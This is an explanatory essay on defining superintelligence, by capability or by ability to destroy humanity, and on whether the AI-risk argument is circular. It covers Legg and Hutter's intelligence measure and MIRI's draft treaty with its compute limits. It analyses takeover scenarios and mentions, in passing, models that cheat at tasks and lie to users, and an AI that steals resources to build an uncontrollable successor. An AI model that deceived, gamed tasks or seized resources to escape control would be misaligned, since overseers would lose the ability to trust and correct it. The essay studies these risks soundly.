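# Defining Superintelligence by Capability or by Dangerous Scenario: Is the Risk Argument Circular?

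## Two ways to define superintelligence, and why the choice matters

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that would far surpass human beings. It is still hypothetical, and writers define it differently. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of such AI, counts an AI as superintelligent only if its superhuman cognitive performance is enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

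Bostrom's capability definition classes a system by how well it performs cognitive tasks compared with humans, while the treaty's scenario definition classes it by what it could do in the world. Bostrom's wording is a common starting point, and he reused it in a survey of experts, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the original passage at greater length. In that passage, Bostrom left open how a superintelligence works and whether it has conscious experience, and said his book would investigate the consequences, so readers can't infer from his definition what a superintelligence could do to people.

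The choice of definition matters because "superintelligence" is a term in an argument that AI threatens the whole human species. Critics accuse the argument's proponents of defining the word to include the danger.

### The risk argument in four lines

Reduced to its bones, the argument runs:

1. Someone will probably build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence could overpower humanity.
3. A superintelligence would probably have goals that lead it to do so.
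4. So a catastrophe for humanity is likely.

(How likely depends on the probabilities of the premises taken together.)

Published versions of the argument divide the premises differently. Müller and Cannon combine premises 1 and 2 into a "singularity claim" that people may realistically expect superintelligent AI and would be unable to control it. They replace premise 3 with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This thesis is weaker than premise 3 because it implies only that bad goals are possible, not that they are probable. Their conclusion, that AI poses a risk of human extinction, is correspondingly weaker. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* discusses the AI's goals first, then treats the ability of badly motivated AI systems to take control from humans as a separate claim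 that needs its own support.

A simple way to find out what a definition changes is to strike out the word "superintelligence" and write the definition in its place.

| | With a capability definition | With a scenario definition |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Someone will probably build an AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. | Someone will probably build an AI that could destroy humanity. |
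| Premise 2 | An AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task could overpower humanity. | An AI that could destroy humanity could overpower humanity. |
| Premise 3 | An AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task would probably have goals that lead it to overpower humanity. | An AI that could destroy humanity would probably have goals that lead it to do so. |

Under a capability definition, premise 2 is a factual claim that capability leads to power. A person could grant that some future AI will outdo every mathematician, engineer and negotiator, and still doubt that it could defeat states that have armies and control the electricity supply. Evidence could count for or against that doubt. Under a scenario definition, premise 2 cannot be false, because an AI without that power would not count as a superintelligence.

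The doubt remains, but it now applies to premise 1. Anyone who agrees that people will build an AI "that could destroy humanity" has agreed both that they will build a very capable AI and that its capability will be enough to destroy humanity. A sceptic who disputed premise 2 will now dispute premise 1 on the same grounds. Premise 3, the step from power to harm, is a factual claim on either reading, because the treaty's test is that an AI *could* destroy humanity, and an AI that could do so might never do it.

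People who worry about AI disagree about which kind of system to worry about. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, Raemon proposed the separate name "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that could strategically outthink humanity as a whole. One participant thought it quite possible to build an AI smarter than any single human without everyone dying. Another objected to the new name because whether an AI overwhelms humanity depends on the state of the world as well as its intelligence, particularly on the countermeasures people have in place. Someone also suggested "takeover-capable AI", which doesn't mention intelligence. Forum comments are weak evidence about AI, but these show that some people who fear a takeover consider it an open question whether capability would lead to power.

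### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument predates the word "superintelligence". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man "however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

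Only part of this follows from the definition. If a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, it must also surpass them at designing machines. But the explosion requires a further assumption, that each improvement makes the next one easy enough for the process to continue. Each new design might instead require more extra effort than the last one's extra intelligence could supply. Good's definition also leaves open whether the machine would meet his condition about docility.

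Good's definition also leaves open whether an ultraintelligent machine would help or harm people. He began his paper by stating that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, and he thought someone would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error doesn't count against his definition, which doesn't predict whether or when anyone will build the machine.

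The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge adopted Good's definition but reached a much darker view. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences" of the idea: such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge supported this claim with a thought experiment rather than the definition. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that the prisoners would find a way out over years of their own time. The thought experiment may not persuade everyone, since a prisoner who thinks fast may still have no means of escape, but it is an argument for premise 2 that readers can assess.

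Later writers differ in how much they argue for the step from superior intelligence to power over humans. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, describes a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human, then separately asks why an AI that wanted to take over the world should have any chance of doing so. Its answer begins with the example of lions, which people keep in zoos even though lions are stronger and faster. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey article, covers the same step in one clause, saying that the systems might decide to end human existence and would have the power to do it "given their superior intelligence". A reader who defines superintelligence by capability will want to know why intelligence brings that power, while one who defines it by a dangerous scenario may not notice that this is an inference.

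### Stipulation, circularity, truth by definition and equivocation

The dispute draws on four ideas from logic and the philosophy of language.

A **stipulative definition** is a declaration of how a speaker will use a word. If an airline stipulates that "infant" means a passenger under two, the parents of a child of two and a half may think the rule unfair, but they cannot call it false, because the airline is not reporting how people use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) contrasts this with a descriptive definition, which aims to match existing usage and can be criticized where it doesn't. The entry also sets a limit on stipulation, the criterion of conservativeness. If a claim can be stated in the old vocabulary and proved with the help of the new word, it must also be provable without that word. Deciding what "superintelligence" means therefore cannot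 establish what an AI could do against an army.

An argument is **circular**, or begs the question, when one of its premises is its own conclusion, or is something that no one who doubts the conclusion would grant. Suppose a salesman says, "You can trust me, because I always tell the truth, and I am telling you that I can be trusted." The logic is valid, because if he always tells the truth, the customer can trust him. But a customer who doubted him at the start has no more reason to believe him at the end. Circularity therefore depends partly on the audience, because a premise that begs the question with one audience can be fair with another that already accepts it.

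A premise is **true by definition** when the meanings of its words are enough to make it true. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are therefore certain to be rational, but the definition doesn't establish whether any exist. Similarly, "A jackpot ticket wins the jackpot" is true, but nobody can infer from it that their own ticket will win. The most famous attempt to get from a definition to a fact about what exists is Anselm's proof of the existence of God. The encyclopedia notes that its key step is the definition of "God".

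**Equivocation** is the use of one word in two senses in an argument that works only if the sense stays the same. For example, someone might argue that their neighbour is a doctor, that doctors can prescribe antibiotics, and that their neighbour can therefore prescribe antibiotics. If the neighbour has a doctorate in medieval history, the first premise is true only if "doctor" means someone with a doctorate, the second is true only if it means a physician, and the conclusion is false. The mistake is easy to miss because each sentence sounds right on its own.

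### Three complaints that critics run together

Critics of the risk argument have made at least three different complaints about its vocabulary, often in the same breath.

One objection is that the argument is circular because its definition of intelligence already contains the conclusion. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as predicting and steering the world. A hostile review in Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, says this "smuggles their conclusion into the definition of intelligence itself". If steering the world is part of intelligence, the reviewer argues, then any sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition, and the book has assumed the dangerous agent whose existence it had to prove.

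The same review also calls the result a tautology, meaning that it is trivially true. This is different from begging the question, because a doubter would reject a question-begging premise but nobody can reject a tautology. If both charges are right, they must apply to different sentences in the argument, and a critic should say which charge applies to which sentence.

The complaint of triviality is easier to see in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), where it appears on its own. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, and the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel decided that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence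 means power, the statement "an AI far more intelligent than us would be far more powerful than us" is true by definition and gives no information about AI.

Other critics complain that the word "superintelligence" changes meaning partway through the argument. The newsletter Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, notes that the introduction to Yudkowsky and Soares's book refers both to AI "smarter than humanity collectively" and to AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". An AI could outperform each person individually and still fall short of what people achieve together. The newsletter's example is chess, where programs beat every human player, although it took humanity collectively to conceive and develop such programs. Müller and Cannon make the same kind of objection about the word "intelligence". In their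 view, it means a general, human-like ability in the premise that AI would escape control, but only skill at finding means to given ends in the orthogonality thesis. They accept each premise under its own sense of the word, but deny that the two can be combined.

These complaints need different replies. To answer a charge of circularity, a defender has to support the disputed premise with grounds that a doubter could accept. If the charge is triviality, the defender can concede that the sentence is empty and point to the factual claim elsewhere in the argument. If it is equivocation, the defender has to use one meaning throughout and check that each premise is still true.

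## Defining superintelligence as better than humans: at what, than whom, and by how much

The phrase "better than humans" leaves open which tasks an AI is better at, which humans it is better than, and by how much. Capability definitions of superintelligence differ on these points and are often vague about them, so a machine could meet one definition and fall far short of another.

### Range, comparison class and margin

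Bostrom defines superintelligence as "greatly" exceeding "humans" in "virtually all domains of interest". This range of tasks is wide, though "virtually" allows exceptions, which he doesn't list. The comparison group is vaguer, because "humans" could mean typical adults, the best specialist in each field, or everyone working together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an AI that reaches a human baseline, later matches "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity", and eventually becomes a "strong superintelligence", vastly above that combined level. The word "strong" suggests that an AI could be superintelligent in the plain sense while still being less capable than humanity as a whole.

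Bostrom also described three forms that superintelligence could take:

- A **speed superintelligence** can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster.
- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinker or organisation across many very general domains.
- A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than elephants or chimpanzees.

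The margin means something different in each case. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would do a year of thinking in 53 minutes. That would be a huge advantage in writing software but a much smaller one in running a clinical trial, because patients wouldn't recover any faster. Bostrom expected that any one form could in time develop the technology to create the others, but that is a forecast, not a consequence of the definitions.

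The philosopher David Chalmers set the margin by analogy. His term for superintelligence is AI++, which must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The margin is much less clear than the choice of whom to compare the machine with, because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance from mouse to human and comparing it with the distance from human to machine. People outperform mice at most of the tasks that people care about, but we can't infer from this how far above people a machine would have to be.

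Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses a similar analogy. In the 2026 Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, he described superintelligence as AI that is better at every cognitive task than any human, and "likely every human combined". He thought that picturing an Einstein in every field understates the gap, and compared it to the gap between an average human and a mouse or an ant. The word "likely" leaves it unclear whether an AI must outperform all humans combined to qualify, or only each individual human.

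The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact comparison class. It requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Its example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. The ASI must outperform them reliably and take perhaps a tenth of the time.

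The imaginary experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the bar would rise whenever people got better tools. In the extreme case, the experts could match any AI by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. The DeepMind team also considered a higher bar, at which a large group of humans could add virtually nothing to what the system does alone, but decided against it.

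| | Range of tasks | Comparison class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | "Humans", not further specified | "Greatly" better |
| Chalmers | Intelligence in general | The most intelligent human | As far as that human is above a mouse |
| Bourgon | Every cognitive task | Any human, likely all humans combined | Like an average human above a mouse or an ant |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Reliably better, and about ten times faster |

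These choices affect how hard each premise of the risk argument is to believe. If a superintelligence only has to beat the best individual in each field, premise 1, that someone will build one, is easier to accept. But premise 2, that it could overpower humanity, is harder to accept, because this AI would face billions of people with organisations and weapons. Under the DeepMind definition, premise 2 looks more plausible and premise 1 is harder to accept. Either choice is legitimate as long as the writer uses it throughout the argument.

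### Four test cases

A pocket calculator greatly exceeds every human at arithmetic, so only its narrow range of tasks keeps it from being a superintelligence. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses the term **savants** for systems that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in only one or a few domains. He counts both a calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold as savants, though they differ enormously in complexity.

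AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any human player. It is more general than a calculator, because the same learning method worked for three games, but board games are a tiny part of what people do. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude its predecessor AlphaGo from their definition of superintelligence, along with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

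Whether a large firm counts as superintelligent depends on what it is compared with. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, which no individual could do in a lifetime. Compared with single people, the firm is superhuman at many tasks, but not all, since ten thousand employees don't play better chess than the best player among them. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence excludes today's firms because it requires performance far beyond anything that now exists, while the DeepMind definition uses a firm of this size as the standard of comparison. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that large organisations are already superintelligences in effect when compared with individuals, and that people mostly keep them under control. His argument offers some reassurance about AI that outperforms individuals, but much less about AI that also outperforms organisations.

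The leading AI models of late 2026 are harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues list what AI had achieved by then. In mathematics, it proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, can break down in finite time. It also produced a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about quantum speed-ups, in a language that lets a computer check each step. One batch of AI work produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. In programming, AI translated 500,000 lines of code into another language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. No mathematician or programmer has a comparable record over so short a time.

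But the same report finds that today's models are clearly weak at learning continually from new experience, handling very long inputs, and planning robustly. Anyone who runs a project for a year needs all three skills. A model with this profile doesn't meet Bourgon's definition, which covers every cognitive task, or the DeepMind definition. It probably doesn't meet Bostrom's either, unless "virtually all" can exclude planning.

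Sotos's term doesn't suit it either, because it excels in more than a few domains. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "savant" more broadly, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt her usage. Her savant systems exceed humans in at least one respect and fall short of ordinary human ability in others, however general they are. She classes both savants and superintelligences as "hyperintelligent" AI, but a superintelligence has no significant intellectual deficits compared with humans. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard. A savant in her sense could already be dangerous if it had the relevant strengths.

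### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) includes all tasks instead of choosing them by hand. They started from the informal definition that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Patel gave almost the same definition before he was asked about Trump. Legg and Hutter then turned theirs into a formula.

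In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent takes actions, and an environment responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time, whereas zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent player will notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter thought that almost any game, problem or test could take this form.

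The formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
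- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with 20 bits about one in a million. A perfect score in the 20-bit environment therefore adds about as much to the total as a score of 0.001 in the 10-bit one. This is why Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score. It performs very well in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else, so a crude program that learns which actions tend to bring rewards scores higher. AlphaZero's trained chess player would also score low for this reason.

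The formula replaces a vague range of tasks with an exact one, but it doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with. Legg and Hutter didn't know how high a person would score, so the threshold for a "superhuman" score is also unknown. They thought people might do no better than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no general method exists for calculating $K$. Showing that the shortest program for an environment is 500 bits long requires ruling out every shorter program. The obvious way is to run them all and check their output, but some will still be running after a century. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to tell which programs will ever stop, so a program that is still running might still finish and produce the right description.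 *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) cites the halting problem as the reason the measure is incomputable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness call the original a purely theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

The weights cause another problem, which would remain even with unlimited computing power. A program that is short in one computer language may be long in another, so $K$ depends on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter note that switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits to $K$, the length of a program that translates between them, and that this number is small for reasonable computers. But $K$ is in the exponent of the weight, so a translator of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

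Hutter himself later showed how much the choice of weighting matters. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) imagined an environment in which an agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none. They chose a weighting that gives this environment 99.9% of the total. Under that weighting, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first move.

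Leike and Hutter used related constructions to bring AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference computer, almost to the bottom of the scale. They also found a weighting under which an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. One could object that they chose the weights to produce these results. They agreed that their reference computers are unnatural, but knew of no accepted test for a natural one.

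*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a less contrived objection. An agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. The environments that matter for the risk argument contain parliaments, armies and power stations. They would presumably be far more complex, so an agent's performance in them would hardly affect its score.

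Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say they don't use the score literally. They use it to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum with AIXI at the top, and they describe ASI itself in words.

### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that general intelligence has a single, non-arbitrary scale. They accept something close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, on which a system is generally intelligent if it can use what it knows to reach many different goals in many different settings. But there are many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. To get one number, someone has to divide the goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts. They argue that no division or weighting is uniquely correct. If "Model X" gives a system an intelligence of 3.56,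 a "Model Y" that is about equally plausible will give a very different result.

In an invented example, two AI systems take a mathematics test and a planning test, and the best human experts score 50 out of 100 on each.

| | Mathematics | Planning | Overall, if mathematics counts for 70% | Overall, if mathematics counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 40 | 78.5 | 56.5 |
| System B | 60 | 70 | 63 | 67 |
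| Best human experts | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

System A scores higher overall than System B only if mathematics counts for more than about 46% of the total, and the test results can't determine what that percentage should be. System A also beats the human experts overall under both weightings, although it is worse than they are at planning. A definition based on an average could therefore class it as superhuman, while one that required superiority in each domain would not.

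A third system, C, that scored 96 in mathematics and 75 in planning would beat both of the others at both tasks, so it would come first under any weighting. A definition that requires superiority at every task, such as the main part of Bourgon's, therefore doesn't need a single scale. The lack of one is a serious problem for the margins that Bourgon and Chalmers define by comparison with mice, which make sense only if differences in intelligence have a common unit.

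Bostrom's definition is in between. It needs no overall score, but whether a system is better in "virtually all domains" depends on how one counts domains. Someone who divided mathematics into nineteen branches and treated planning as one domain could report that System A beats the experts in 95% of domains. A single computable number, such as perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to show that it tracks the abilities in question.

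The blogger Scott Alexander defends the ordinary concept of intelligence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He compares it to strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, and this is a useful thing to know even though "strength" bundles together grip, biceps, boxing and much else. Whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer. The bundle is useful because its parts tend to go together. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands, and one of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. (A correlation of 1 would mean that each score predicted the other perfectly.)

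Alexander grants that close cases may have no ranking, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure. They still disagree about how closely abilities go together in AI. The correlation between abilities in people can't settle this, because people share a brain design and much of their schooling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models can beat the average person on IQ tests without having the broad competence that such scores suggest in a human. They call AI a "strange intelligence" for this reason, and expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human minds and AI have different architectures. This prediction concerns premise 1, and the evidence for it is that today's models are still uneven. It could prove wrong if developers fix the weak spots one at a time.

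Hanson had made a related complaint in 2011, in a parody called "The Betterness Explosion". He imagined someone discovering a grand unified theory of betterness and using it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to improve the theory. After several rounds, this person is so much better at everything that they could conquer the world, so it seems very important that they be nice.

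The story is absurd because "betterness" covers many unrelated improvements. Hanson argued that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" in much the same way, to mean mental betterness in general. In his view, making something broadly smarter means improving many separate capabilities, and there is usually no quick way to do that.

One reply is that a common mechanism could produce many mental skills, even though no common mechanism produces good jokes, good hair and good investments. Alexander thinks that large neural networks are such a mechanism. In his account, a bigger network with more training data tends to improve at a very wide range of cognitive tasks at once. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on both the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, although OpenAI didn't design a separate faculty for either. The success of general-purpose models since 2011 strongly supports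 this reply.

Hanson looks closer to right about how the improvements come about. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains in AI algorithms to many small changes, and only a small part to breakthroughs. But small changes can add up fast. They estimate that better algorithms, better chips and more spending together increase the effective computing power behind AI about tenfold every year. Hanson's parody is therefore a better argument against a sudden leap from a single insight than against superintelligence itself. An AI that became better than people at virtually everything through thousands of separate improvements would still meet Bostrom's definition.

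### Whether the tasks include strategy, persuasion and weapons design

It matters a great deal to the risk argument whether "virtually all domains of interest" includes strategy, persuasion and the design of weapons. On an ordinary reading it does, since all three are cognitive tasks in which people take a strong interest. Bourgon expects a superintelligence to be good at strategy, persuasion and manipulation. When his interviewer objected that the smartest people don't run the world, he replied that people mean different things by intelligence, and that he would count persuasiveness as one of the skills that make it up. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, in terms of predicting and steering the world, covers such skills even more directly.

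Sotos argues from the definition that extraordinarily capable software for biotechnology must exist before a superintelligence does, because a superintelligence has to excel in "all domains of interest". But Bostrom wrote "virtually all". Sotos's own diagram of a hypothetical superintelligence shows it exceeding human performance in 17 of 20 domains, and the definition allows biotechnology to be one of the other three. Even if the definition required excellence in biotechnology, that ability could arrive at the same time as the others.

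If a writer does include these skills, part of premise 2 becomes true by definition. Doubts about that part then become doubts about premise 1, as they do under a scenario definition. For example, someone who thinks no AI could be much more persuasive than the best human politicians would have to doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence.

The definition still doesn't guarantee that the AI would succeed. Legg and Hutter use an example to separate intelligence from success. A questioner repeatedly offers a player a ten-dollar note, which the player gets by answering "Yes". By the thirteenth note, "Yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who gives it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

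More skill would help an AI foresee some dangers of this kind, but not those it had no evidence of. Genewein and colleagues add limits that apply at any level of intelligence: information is incomplete, many experiments can run only as fast as the physical processes involved, and building things takes time, energy and materials. What an AI could achieve with its superior skills would also depend on what it controlled at the start and what its opponents did. For example, the best chess program in the world will lose if it has only a king against a competent player's king and queen.

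## Defining superintelligence by what it could do to humanity

Scenario definitions take account of an AI's circumstances as well as its skills. MIRI's draft treaty contains the clearest definition of this kind.

### The definition in MIRI's draft treaty

*Article II* of the treaty counts a system as an artificial superintelligence only if its cognitive performance is superhuman and enough for it to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A simple computer with control of every nuclear missile wouldn't count, because its power wouldn't come from intelligence. An early-warning system that started a nuclear war by misreading a radar signal wouldn't count either, because it wouldn't have planned anything. Even an AI that outperformed every scientist and general wouldn't count if humanity's combined resistance would still defeat it.

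Destroying humanity is also different from overpowering it. Read strictly, the definition excludes an AI that could take permanent control of every government but couldn't kill everyone. It includes an AI that could kill everyone but would stop working a few weeks later because nobody was left to run the power stations. The drafters probably didn't mean to exclude the first kind of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), MIRI's later and longer version of the proposal, describes the greatest risk as AI that could permanently disempower humanity, and treats extinction as a plausible result.

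The later version keeps the treaty's definition word for word, but in their introduction Scher and colleagues define superintelligence by capability, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". They point out that AI went in five years from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions, and suggest that a few more years might take it well beyond human level in all or nearly all domains. This is evidence that someone will build an AI that meets the introduction's definition. To conclude that it would also meet the treaty's definition, a reader needs a reason to think that so much capability would be enough to defeat humanity. Scher and colleagues give one when they discuss defensive technology, but it is a separate argument.

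The treaty's definition doesn't cover what the AI would choose to do. The AI safety researcher Steven Adler makes the same distinction in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where he writes of a system capable enough to kill everyone "if it wanted to". The preamble to the 2025 agreement goes much further, expressing alarm that developing superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". That claim needs an argument that an AI able to kill everyone would do so, and Scher and colleagues base theirs on how developers train AI. They argue that automated training sets the values of up to trillions of numbers inside a model, that nobody can adjust these by hand to give the model a particular goal, and that developers have already caught models cheating at tasks and lying to users. They also think developers are not on track to solve the problem in time, but say they won't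 fully defend that view.

### A test that nobody can run

The treaty calls its definition "operational". In science, an operational definition comes with a procedure for finding out whether a word applies. For example, a geologist can define one mineral as harder than another if it can scratch the other, and then test this by rubbing them together. The treaty's definition has no usable procedure. Only the destruction of humanity would conclusively prove that an AI could cause it, and a failed attempt wouldn't rule out that the AI could succeed with a different plan. The treaty also has to take effect before there is such an AI to test.

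Testers could gather weaker evidence by measuring how good an AI is at long-term planning, biology and breaking into computers, and then judging whether those skills would be enough to meet the definition. But that judgement would depend on an estimate of the world's defences, and governments that distrust each other would have to agree on it.

A clause directly under the definition addresses this problem. If someone develops AI without permission from the treaty's international authority and exceeds the treaty's limits, the parties must assume that the developer is trying to create a superintelligence. Inspectors therefore only have to check for a permit and measure the size of the project, without proving what the finished model could do or what its makers intended. Some drug laws similarly presume that anyone carrying more than a certain weight of heroin means to sell it.

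In the 2025 agreement, the main limits apply to the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, that a computer performs while training an AI:

- Above 10²² FLOP, developers must report a training run in advance and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, the agreement bans further training of models that existed before it took effect.
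- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans all training, apart from exceptions that its technical body may grant for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lowest limit and two years to reach the highest. Any larger group of chips has to go into a monitored facility. The original treaty also sets the limit at sixteen chips, which its notes describe as twice the limit that Yudkowsky and Soares called clearly safe in their book.

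The assumption about the developer's aim is a legal rule, and it would often be false as a description. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its DeepSeek-V3 model, three times the highest limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that repeated DeepSeek's training run without permission would count as trying to build a superintelligence, although DeepSeek-V3 was already available and had not caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because they expect models below it to be safe with current training methods, and because it leaves a margin for better methods. So exceeding the limit doesn't show that a model could overpower humanity, or even that the drafters think it could.

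Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a trained AI can do. But nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they limit computing power instead, which they call an "available proxy". The proxy gets less accurate as methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 81 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, roughly two years' worth of ordinary progress.

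For this reason the agreement also restricts research into better training methods. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the technical body may test new models to update the limits, so capability tests can still be used to correct the proxy afterward.

The ban is broad because of the same uncertainty. *Article I* prohibits activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, on the grounds that nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Scher and colleagues compare their proposal with the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. An inspector can tell what a laser is for by studying its design. The drafters do not know which AI designs could destroy humanity, so they cannot limit the ban to those designs.

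### Four grades of dangerous AI

Writers who define superintelligence by a scenario don't all have the same scenario in mind. At least four grades of AI need separate names.

| Grade | Invented example |
|---|---|
| AI that transforms society | It does most office jobs, but would have no chance against an army. |
| AI that could overpower humanity | It would win a conflict with humanity if it started one. |
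| AI that could quickly build an AI that could overpower humanity | It would lose such a conflict today, but with enough chips it could design a winning successor within a year. |
| AI that actually does the harm | It has wiped out humanity. |

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy used the term "transformative AI" for AI powerful enough to change society radically. The change could be good or bad, and the AI might do exactly what people asked of it. An AI that put a third of the workforce out of a job would transform society, but that alone would be no reason to expect human extinction.

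An AI that could build an overpowering successor calls for different precautions from one that is already overpowering. In the discussion of Raemon's proposed name, Buck argued that people can still try to stop the first kind from building anything stronger. He thought it very likely that such an AI could build an uncontrollable one within months or years if it got or stole enough resources, but not obvious that it could do so with very few. Guarding the chips might therefore stop an AI that still needs them to build its successor, but would be too late once the successor exists. Scher and colleagues want to stop even earlier, before anyone creates an AI that can automate AI research.

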